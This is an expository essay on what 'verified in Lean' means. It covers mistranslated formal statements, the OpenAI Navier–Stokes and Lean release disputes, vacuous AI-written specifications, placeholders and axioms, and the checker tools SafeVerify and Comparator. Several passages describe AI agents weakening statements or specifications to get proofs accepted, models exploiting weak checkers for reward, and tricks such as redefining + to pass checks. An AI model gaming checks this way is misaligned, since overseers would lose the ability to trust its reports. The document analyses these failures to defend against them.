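Buzzard argues that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that the statement contains no mistakes that would make the theorem false. A sound kernel will never accept a proof of the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Similarly, if one of the sporadic groups were defined incorrectly, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete.

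Other mistakes leave a theorem true or make it easier to prove, so a successful proof doesn't rule them out. If the list contained an extra group that wasn't simple, it would still include every finite simple group. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, there would be fewer groups to classify.

Suppose a statement is faithful to the intended meaning with probability h, and contains a mistake that makes it easy to prove with probability e. In all other cases it is false. If the producer proves a faithful statement with probability r and always proves an easy one, the probability that a proved statement is faithful is

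hr / (hr + e).

As an invented example, let the probability that a statement is faithful be h = 90%, and the probability that it is mistaken but easy to prove be e = 2%. If the producer is certain to prove a faithful statement (r = 1), a proof raises the probability that the statement is faithful from 90% to 98%. If r is only 1%, a proof lowers it to 31%. A proof is evidence that a statement is faithful only if the producer is more likely to prove a faithful statement than a mistaken one. Here, a fifth of the mistaken statements are easy to prove, so r has to be above 20%. The classification of finite simple groups meets this condition more easily than an open problem would, because mathematicians already had a proof for Axiom's AI agents to follow.

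*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a mistranslation that made a false claim provable. The example comes from FaithformBench, a test by Cornish and colleagues that includes deliberately wrong steps. One step goes from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51, although the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and a claim with an impossible assumption is vacuously true, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong answer. All the specially trained translators in the test made silent changes of this kind, and the problem was worst in those that translated correct statements best.

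Mistranslations are common in harder mathematics too. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful, so about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", meaning the speed of the fluid becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI published a paper in English and a proof in Lean.

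Lean accepted the formal proof, which shows that the formal theorem is true. This does not show that the paper's argument is right unless the formal proof follows the same argument. News coverage did not always separate these claims. For instance, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that OpenAI's proof is correct, which holds for the Lean proof but not necessarily for the one in the paper.

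Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the two versions differ. They start with a simpler example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. This factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original argument was right.

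Bastounis and colleagues found that Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper is stronger than the closest theorem in the Lean code. The lemma, which is about undoing a certain kind of differentiation, limits the size of the result and its first m derivatives in terms of the original function F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in the proofs. Both proofs express F as a sum of waves with two-dimensional frequencies k. If F has m + 4 derivatives, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Undoing the differentiation can multiply this by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|^m. This leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³, and the sum of this over all frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses an existing result that leaves a fourth power instead of a third, so it needs one more derivative.

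The paper and the Lean code also bound the effect of pressure differently, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two solutions. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how steeply that difference varies, because the Lean proof uses another inequality in place of a theorem that the paper cites.

These mismatches don't cast doubt on the formal theorem, because Lean accepted the whole proof with the weaker lemma. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they make no claim about whether the paper's argument is right. Reed (2026) reports in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift* that Hansen thinks it entirely possible that both proofs work.

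The code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* is described as containing formal versions of "the results presented in" the papers. This could mean just the main theorems, or it could include lemmas such as 8.6. The description also leaves open whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument.

Whether the mismatches matter depends on what a reader wants. If the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof is enough for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to learn the method from the paper or use Lemma 8.6 with four extra derivatives. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof of blow-up for the simpler Euler equations, but the AI-written explanation was barely readable. They then began to work through the steps so they could explain them to other researchers.

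For a safety check, the formal theorem is usually what matters. Someone who wants to know whether a program divides by zero doesn't need an English explanation, as long as the formal statement is about the right program and property.

### Why no translator can always succeed

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation has a limit that better AI can't remove. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, x_k) with whole-number coefficients. The textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

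The algebra is trivial, but the claim makes sense only if N exists. If p = 0 has a solution for every n, N does not exist, and a faithful translator should not translate the claim. The translator therefore has to determine whether N exists.

No algorithm can do this for every polynomial. By a theorem from work on Hilbert's tenth problem, for any computer program there is a polynomial p with nine unknowns such that p = 0 has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. This is harder to decide than the halting problem, because even a machine that could tell whether the program halts on any single input would have to consider infinitely many inputs. More complicated definitions make the problem harder still, without limit.

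Searching for a translation until Lean accepts one doesn't ensure that it matches the textbook. For example, if p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the algebra even though the textbook's definition gives no N for this p.

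The theorem is correct, but it matters less in practice than the paper suggests when it calls faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem". The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is always right. As with program analysis, a translator can still be useful if it sometimes gives up. For example, it could use another Lean function that returns the smallest number with a property only if the user supplies a proof that such a number exists. This would block the translation of x₁ + x₂ − n, but it would also block some sensible definitions for which nobody has found such a proof. Human authors have the same problem, and normally prove that a number exists before they use it.

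Undecidability also doesn't explain the mistranslations found so far. An extra derivative in a lemma is an ordinary difference between two arguments that a careful reader can find. The same is true of a much larger failure that Bastounis and colleagues describe. In 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The project claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find one without a fatal error. Another member, Brian Nugent, found that in the algebraic geometry book, the AI had proved only results already in Mathlib. Meta had mainly used other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

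### A faithful statement of the wrong question

A formal statement can match the official version of a problem and still miss the question people care about. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), Howlett reports that many mathematicians see OpenAI's result this way.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem. The official description of the problem has several alternatives, some of which allow an external force, such as gravity, to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a carefully constructed force to make the equations blow up. Most experts wanted to know whether they can blow up without an external force. Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a contrived force unlike anything in nature. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that OpenAI had answered the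 Clay Institute's version, but that "the most important problem is unsolved".

The official problem had been public since 2000, and experts had read it many times, so careful reading isn't always enough. A solver that searches widely is more likely than a person to find an allowed but unintended way to meet a requirement. This also applies to software specifications, which usually receive much less attention than a million-dollar problem.

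### Two bugs in a verified compression program

Part of the compression program lean-zip has no specification. Ten AI agents wrote the program in Lean, along with proofs about it. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 search for errors in lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. A Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on a copy of the code without the theorems or documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up early because it knew about the proofs. In 105.8 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs.

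One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. Each archive records the size of the compressed data inside it, and lean-zip used this number without checking it. A 156-byte file could record a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip would crash when it tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program avoids this crash by comparing the recorded size with the actual size of the file. The proofs could not have exposed this bug because lean-zip had no theorems about reading archives.

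The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, which can overwrite other memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this bug too. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a better specification for lean-zip would not have removed it.

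The main theorem is also weaker than it may sound. It would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. lean-zip's other theorems, about its compression method, rule out such a trivial program. The main theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker can send any file.

Still, the result is good evidence for verification. The fuzzers found no errors in the code the proofs covered, even though the searcher had hidden the proofs from the agent.

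### How often AI-written specifications are weak

The specification for a piece of code usually has a precondition, which is what the code may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which is what it guarantees about its output. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it can make the proof easier by strengthening the precondition or weakening the postcondition.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example with both faults. A Java function swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. An AI-written postcondition covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be some capital letter, so a function that turned "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. The precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier OpenJML accepted this specification, and also one that required nothing.

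Empty specifications also occur in practice. *Path2Spec* (2026) examined an earlier system, SpecGen, on 125 Java programs with human-written specifications. SpecGen used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model by 2026. Of the 173 pairs of preconditions and postconditions it had to write, 107 passed verification. In a rerun of SpecGen, a large fraction of the verified specifications had no postcondition or only the postcondition "true". A simple version of the paper's own method, which writes a specification for each path through the program, produced no such specifications, so this kind of failure depends on the method as well as the model.

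Newer models still make subtler mistakes. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For one program, different attempts produced postconditions that were too weak, too strong or correct. The verifier accepted the code each time, but tests exposed the incorrect postconditions.

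Models also sometimes misjudge specifications that other models wrote. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for programs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted incorrect outputs and some rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

It is hard to give one overall figure for how often specifications are bad, because verification can also fail because the prover is too weak. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) tried to separate the two causes. Replacing the models' specifications with human-written ones raised the success rate by 5.1 percentage points on average, while keeping the models' specifications and using a stronger prover raised it by 3.1 points. A benchmark that counts only successful proofs would not distinguish these effects,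 and it would also reward vacuous specifications, which even a weak prover can prove.

### Agents that write both the specification and the proof

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an AI system from GitHub's research group that studies a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems about them in Lean, with almost no human labour. The system produced over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

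The bugs are more convincing evidence than the theorems. Developers can confirm a bug by running the program, whoever wrote the specification. A theorem's usefulness depends on its statement, so 1,200 theorems could cover the important requirements or miss them entirely. Rewarding an agent for finished proofs also gives it an incentive to weaken a statement when the intended one is false or hard to prove.

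The agent may also describe the wrong program. If it reads code in one language and writes a model of it in Lean, the proofs apply only to the model. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the SysMoBench benchmark, in which Claude had to describe how the data store Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Etcd uses a version of a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The leading models' specifications on this benchmark scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

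*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) suggests reporting whether the verifier accepted the code, and also whether the code has a postcondition and whether that postcondition refers to a specification separate from the code. A program can check both of these additional properties. The second check makes it harder for an agent to change the requirement along with the implementation. But neither check shows that the specification has the right meaning, which the paper treats as a separate question.

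### Tests for a formal statement

Several tests can expose a wrong statement before anyone relies on it.

| Test | Example of a mistake it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prove known consequences | A definition of a sporadic group that gives the wrong number of elements | Mistakes that don't affect the chosen consequences |
| Try to prove the negation | Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed | A true statement that is too weak |
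| Try to prove that the assumptions contradict each other | 3^x = 5 for a natural number x | Assumptions that are possible but too narrow |
| Change the program and verify it again | A sorting specification that doesn't require the output to hold the same items | A precondition that excludes valid inputs |
| Write the statement again independently | A misreading by one of the writers | A misreading that both writers share |

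For software, proving known consequences works much like ordinary testing. The verifier should be able to prove from the case-swapping function's specification that the input "a" gives "A". With the weak postcondition, it can prove only that the result is a capital letter, so the test fails. Inputs such as "+" expose the overly narrow precondition. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* also uses negative tests, which are claims that the verifier should be unable to prove. If it proves one, the specification is wrong.

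A proof of the negation shows that the statement is false, but failing to find one shows little, because the negation of a subtly wrong statement could be as hard to prove as the original theorem. It makes sense to put as much effort into proving the negation as into proving the statement, since even a strong prover will never show that the statement is false if it only tries to prove it.

We can test whether a specification rules out incorrect programs by changing the program and checking whether it still passes. Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, so the specification is too weak. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input would make that program fail.

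*Spec-Harness* reports a score based on many such changes. The faulty specification for the case-swapping function scored 0.36, and one that fixed the exact result for every input scored 0.94. The empty specification should have scored zero, since it allows every output. It scored 0.09 because OpenJML could not prove a range check in one of the altered programs, a failure unrelated to the specification. Testers therefore need to look at why altered programs failed, as well as how many did.

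If the proofs are about a model of a program, testers can also run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this as a low-effort way to catch translation errors, though it doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. A stronger option is to translate the code mechanically, with a translator that has been proved correct or checked independently.

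Two people can check a formal statement by independently writing it from the same description and then trying to prove their versions equivalent. The comparison is informative only when it is between definitions, for example if it shows that two specifications allow the same outputs for every possible input. Proving two theorems equivalent doesn't show that they mean the same thing, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Once someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the infinitude of the prime numbers, it is easy to prove in Lean that each holds exactly when the other does.

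An AI model can also translate the formal statement back into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must then check the second translation too. Still, a model can help people find mistakes even if it can't certify that there are none. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the two parts of OpenAI's proof they suspected, it described each mismatch in under four minutes, and they could check its answers by hand.

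A rough calculation shows why an AI judge isn't enough by itself. In the study of graduate-level mathematics, 29 of every 100 translations compiled but were unfaithful. If a judge missed a quarter of these, as in the Verus study, and accepted all the faithful ones, about one in nine accepted statements would still have the wrong meaning.

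## Keeping verified results apart from unverified ones

A large project can contain thousands of proved results and a few unproved ones. Calling the whole project "verified" hides the unproved ones, so the word is more useful when applied to a single result. A result is verified when a particular version of a checker has accepted a proof of a particular formal statement from a particular list of assumptions.

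A proof that passes a checker may still not establish the intended result, because the formal statement may be weaker than that result, an assumption may be false, or the checker may have a bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel bug behind the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture let the proof pass even when users checked it with comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for suspicious proofs. A record that a proof was checked with comparator is therefore incomplete without the version.

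### One missing proof

The repaired version of the earlier division program computes d = x² + 7 in 64 bits from a 32-bit x, then divides 100 by d. Suppose someone splits the safety proof into six results and leaves a placeholder for one of them, B, to prove later.

| Result | Uses | Own proof | Unproved assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x² is at most (2^32 − 1)² | – | Complete | None |
| B: x² + 7 fits in 64 bits | A | Placeholder | B |
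| C: x² + 7 is at least 7 over the integers | – | Complete | None |
| D: the stored d is at least 7 | B, C | Complete | B |
| E: the division never fails | D | Complete | B |
| F: the quotient is at most 14 | D | Complete | B |

Five of the six proofs are complete, but only A and C are verified without further assumptions. D uses B, and E and F use D, so all three are verified only on the assumption that B is true.

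To find a result's assumptions, we take those its own proof makes and add the assumptions of every result it uses:

assumptions(r) = own(r) ∪ assumptions(s₁) ∪ … ∪ assumptions(sₙ),

where s₁ to sₙ are the results that r uses directly. A result is therefore only as verified as the weakest thing it depends on. Keeping the full list also shows where work is needed. Once someone proves B, the results D, E and F become verified without any change to their own proofs.

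B happens to be true. If the program stored d in 32 bits, the corresponding claim would be false, but the kernel would still accept the proofs of D, E and F. The project would then contain a complete proof that the division never fails, even though it fails for x = 479,772,853.

The risk grows with the number of placeholders a theorem depends on. If it depends on 20, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%.

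### Placeholders, extra axioms and compiled code

Lean's placeholder is the word "sorry", and Rocq's is "Admitted". In F\*, another verification language, developers can admit a whole module, so the tool accepts the module's claims without checking their proofs. Placeholders let people plan a long proof before filling in the details, but they are easy to overlook. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the theorem depends on a lemma with a placeholder. In the example, D, E and F would all have the mark.

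Searching the files for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, isn't reliable either. A search can flag files that are meant to contain the word. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes an earlier OpenAI release of ten results in which "sorry" appeared only in the files that pose the problems, where it marks the gap for a solution. A search can also miss the placeholder, because a tactic can insert it without the word appearing in the file. In Lean 4.9.0, one tactic sometimes did this when it failed, and Lean gave no warning. Some of the proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, were invalid because they relied on this bug.

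An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and users can declare others. Declaring one can be reasonable when a proof relies on a known theorem that would take years to formalize. But Jason Rute, who started a discussion among Lean users about proofs of famous problems, warns that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust" (Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*).

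A false axiom is worse than a missing proof of a true lemma, because anything follows from it. Symbolic Software (2026) found such a case in libcrux, Cryspen's open-source cryptography library. Some of the library's code uses processor instructions that work on several numbers at once. The proofs about this code rely on axioms describing what the instructions do, and a wrong specification made those axioms false. Proofs that used them were unsound, even if every other step was right.

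Compiled evaluation is a third way to add assumptions. It replaces a slow calculation in the kernel with compiled code, so the trusted base includes the compiler and every fast function that a library substitutes for a slower logical definition. Trail of Bits exploited compiled evaluation in its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

People sometimes use compiled evaluation without realizing it. In the discussion Rute started, Boris Alexeev wrote that he had posted such proofs "unknowingly". The company Harmonic also used compiled evaluation in its Lean proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

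### Listing a theorem's assumptions

Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other results. Lean treats each placeholder as an axiom, so the list for E would show that something is unproved, but not that the gap is in B. The list also includes any extra axioms and any use of compiled evaluation. Checking this list would have exposed the invalid DeepSeek proofs.

Some tools let users approve exceptions, which the result's label must then list too. Axiom Math's documentation for its proof checker, *verify proof*, describes an option to permit placeholders in named lemmas. The tool then ignores any errors or forbidden axioms inside those lemmas. Users can also approve axioms by a pattern in their names, for example to allow compiled evaluation, but an attacker could give a false axiom a name that matches the pattern.

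The list doesn't protect against code that interferes with Lean itself. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean builds the project, and in 2023 Jannis Limperg used one to add a proof of False that didn't appear in the list. A tool called lean4checker, probably written in response, runs the stored results through the kernel again to catch any that were added without a proper check.

lean4checker can check only what it receives. A project on algebraic equations had 10,657 results that one equation implies another and 586,925 that one doesn't. In Rute (2025), in *Checks for correctness*, the question to its members was whether all of these had actually reached lean4checker. Rute had no particular reason to suspect a problem, but a report of "no errors" would look the same if some results were missing.

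The axioms listed for a theorem can also change when its written proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test of 26 Lean files from a website written by instances of an AI model. Many of the site's pages stated that their theorems didn't need Classical.choice, one of the standard axioms. Under Lean 4.36.0, eight theorems listed it, because Lean now found a different proof of a basic fact about equality. The theorems were still true and meant the same, but the statements about their axioms had become wrong.

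### Comparing a submission with a protected statement

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example of a trick that gets past all these checks. A file first redefines + on natural numbers as multiplication, then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is valid because 1 × 0 = 0. The file builds, the kernel accepts the proof on a second check, the list of axioms looks normal, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

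Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, tested seven small files that all built successfully, five of which appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing axioms exposed two of the tricks, and rechecking the proofs with the kernel exposed another. Three files with misleading definitions or types passed every automated check, including one by a second kernel, and only reading the statement and its definitions revealed the problem.

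The remedy is to keep a trusted copy of the statement in a file that the proof's author can't change. *SafeVerify* runs the results in this file and in the submission through the kernel, then compares the two files. Each theorem must have the same name and statement in both, and definitions must match unless the trusted file leaves them for the author to complete. The submission may use only the three standard axioms.

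That exception for definitions can also let an author change a test. Suppose the trusted file leaves a sorting function blank and defines a test that runs the function and checks that its output is in order. Because the test depends on the blank function, SafeVerify lets the author replace the test, for example with one that always passes. Its documentation suggests avoiding this by writing the test to take any sorting function as an input. SafeVerify also doesn't recheck imported files or look for fast functions that replace logical definitions.

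*Comparator*, from the nonprofit that develops Lean, adds protection against code that attacks the checking process. It works as follows:

1. Build the trusted file and the submission in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change on the computer.
2. Export the results from both in a format that a separate program can read.
3. Check that the theorem and everything used to state it are the same in both.
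4. Check that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Send the submitted results through the kernel again, and through nanoda too if the user wishes.

This catches the redefined +, because the + in the submission differs from the one in the trusted file. It still relies on the kernel, the sandbox and the trusted statement. It is also reliable only if the user hasn't already built the submission outside the sandbox, where the submission's code could have altered the trusted file.

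Comparator's check is not enough when the author has to supply an answer as well as a proof. For example, a trusted file might require a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". An author could define the answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a person or another program to check the answer.

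Since version 4.35.0, Lean has also had a command, lake check, that exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox. De Moura recommends its stricter mode, which uses several kernels. The command then lists the axioms used anywhere in the export, which includes Lean's own basic library. When Artificial Wasteland ran it on a theorem that uses no axioms, the command still listed all three standard ones. Users therefore have to request each theorem's axioms separately.

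| Check | What it catches | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Building the project | Rejected steps and placeholders in a theorem's own proof | Placeholders in other results it uses |
| Listing axioms | Placeholders anywhere below the theorem, extra axioms, compiled evaluation | Results added without a kernel check, changed definitions |
| lean4checker | Results added without a kernel check | Changed definitions, missing theorems, maliciously damaged files |
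| SafeVerify | Changed statements, extra axioms | Faults in imports, unsafe replacements for definitions |
| Comparator | Changed statements, extra axioms, most attacks on the checking process | A wrong trusted statement, kernel or sandbox bugs |
| lake check with several kernels | Proofs that exploit a bug in only some of the kernels | A statement that differs from the intended one |

How many of these checks are worthwhile depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking all of them with comparator. When Rute proposed a standard checker, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, objected that rechecking everything would be too slow for AI training or automatic grading. The developer of SafeVerify, who posts as GasStationManager, replied that a weak checker does the most harm in AI training, because a model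 rewarded for accepted proofs will use any exploit it finds. Both points seem right. A company could use a faster check during training, but it shouldn't call the resulting proofs verified without running the full one.

### The OpenAI release and Buzzard's four questions

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. In a post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard says around 45% of them came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code and doesn't explain the difference. For around 38 of the 290, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

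OpenAI had never claimed that it did. It had only provided Lean code to go with the papers, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formal proofs were finished. In one of the papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture.

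By Buzzard's count, the Lean code states the main theorem for about 252 of the 722 papers (35%), so "OpenAI's results are verified in Lean" is not true of most of the release. OpenAI has already retracted three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who wants to rely on a Lean project, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
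2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

For many of the papers in the release, nobody had answered all four when he wrote in November. He saw no reason to expect any of them to fail.

Even checking whether a proof compiles can be hard. Before trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard put it in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. When his computer ran out of memory, he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a 96-core machine, and the code compiled on it.

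Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to its 26 files. Two no longer compiled under the current version of Lean, but after repairs all 26 compiled and passed six kernel checks. When AI agents compared the files with the site's ordinary-language descriptions, they found 13 sentences that claimed more than the files proved. The site corrected those sentences, and the agents listed 20 more possible mismatches for later. In many of these, the file proved something about its own definition, while the page described the real thing the definition was meant to represent.

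### The libcrux dispute

libcrux includes code for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. Cryspen's developers write the code in Rust and use F\* to prove that parts of it are correct. On February 5, 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

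Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen CE Labs, reports a false lemma about a function that reads 12-bit numbers. These numbers range from 0 to 4,095, but the lemma stated that each fits in a single bit. Someone had apparently copied it from the 1-bit version without changing the bit width. Another lemma gave the correct limit of 12 bits, but its proof relied on the false lemma.

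F\* would have rejected the false lemma if it had checked the proof. But the developers had marked the module as slow to check, and the build admitted slow modules by default. Symbolic Software found no automated job that turned the full check on. The project's information about this module was contradictory:

| Place | Status of the module |
|---|---|
| Verification table in the documentation | "Yes" for all three kinds of check, including correctness |
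| Comment at the top of the file | "Lax", meaning not fully checked |
| Default build | Admitted without proof |

The formal specification of ML-KEM also contained mistakes. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them. To expand y, the standard takes 3,329y + 2^(d−1), divides by 2^d and rounds down. The formal specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1), so for d = 1 it turned 0 into 832 instead of 0. The Rust code used the right formula. An attempt to complete the proof that the code matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake, but the build admitted that module too, without proof, while the documentation listed it as fully verified.

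These mistakes matter because users relied on a verification table to see which parts had been proved, and the table was wrong about at least two modules. The claim "no bugs in the verified code" is also hard to test if nobody has checked some of the modules that count as verified. The mistakes didn't make the Rust code compute anything wrong.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argued that guarantees apply only to verified modules, and that users must still trust the compilers and review the rest. He wrote that Cryspen documents which modules and properties it has proved, and that it had begun making this documentation more precise. He also wrote that all the code must pass verification before developers merge any change. Symbolic Software's later account of the slow modules conflicts with this last claim.

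His broader point about where bugs occur has good support. HACL\*, an older library that he worked on, contains 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but bug reports more often involved its roughly 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

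Nadim Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so he isn't a neutral judge of the dispute. His comparison with Amazon's verified cryptography library is still useful because he found the same kinds of failure in both projects. They differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically. Anyone can also check the build settings and the table.

Cryspen fixed two further bugs in March, and its *Security Policy* promises advisories for releases that fix bugs. The documentation of *libcrux 0.0.4* gives each package a badge, and one of these badges marks packages where most or all of the default code isn't verified. That badge is a useful warning, but it covers a whole package, which can contain both proved and admitted modules. A table generated by the build would be more reliable, because a module could get a "yes" only after F\* had checked its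 proofs.

### How people read the label

Even experts find it hard to tell what a Lean certificate covers. In the discussion Rute started in December 2025, Elliot Glazer described a referee who receives a paper with one technical lemma proved in Lean. The referee might reasonably not know what still needs checking, and Glazer thought the best available advice was probably to "consult a Lean expert".

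Timothy Chow suggested separating famous conjectures from ordinary lemmas. For a famous conjecture, experts can agree on a trusted statement in advance and check every claimed proof against it. An unfamiliar lemma in a new paper has no such statement, so the referee has to compare the Lean version with the text, even if the author is honest. Rute wanted trusted files for many open problems, but Joseph Myers pointed out that Mathlib first needs more of the definitions used to state them.

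These impressions come from people who know Lean well, and they don't show how often other readers misunderstand a label. But they suggest that some of the confusion comes from missing information, which a better label could supply.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. In his view, Lean mechanizes a skeptic who refuses to accept a claim without proof, but a certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own skepticism.

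For most readers this is correct, since few will compile the code or read the definitions. But the authority is unusually easy to test, because anyone with the proof and enough computing power can run another kernel, and a single false theorem would show that something was wrong. For someone who only needs to know that a program is safe, the greater danger is a label without enough information to repeat the check.

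A good label for the Lech paper would name Corollary 5.4 as the verified result, identify the file with its formal statement, list the axioms, and give the version of each checker. It would list the conjecture itself as unverified in Lean. OpenAI's earlier release of ten results came close, with a file that recorded each theorem's location, axioms and review status. The checker version is easy to forget. Of the 25 sets of instructions that Artificial Wasteland had published for rechecking its proofs, only one specified which version of Lean to use.

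## What safety standards ask of a tool that can be wrong

The people who approve software for an aircraft or a car want evidence about the tool that produced a verified result, as well as a clear label on the result. Gathering this evidence is called tool qualification, and it lets developers use the tool's output in place of checks they would otherwise have to do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, says that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires "confidence at least equivalent to that of" the processes the tool replaces. A tool needs no qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces.

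### Aircraft software

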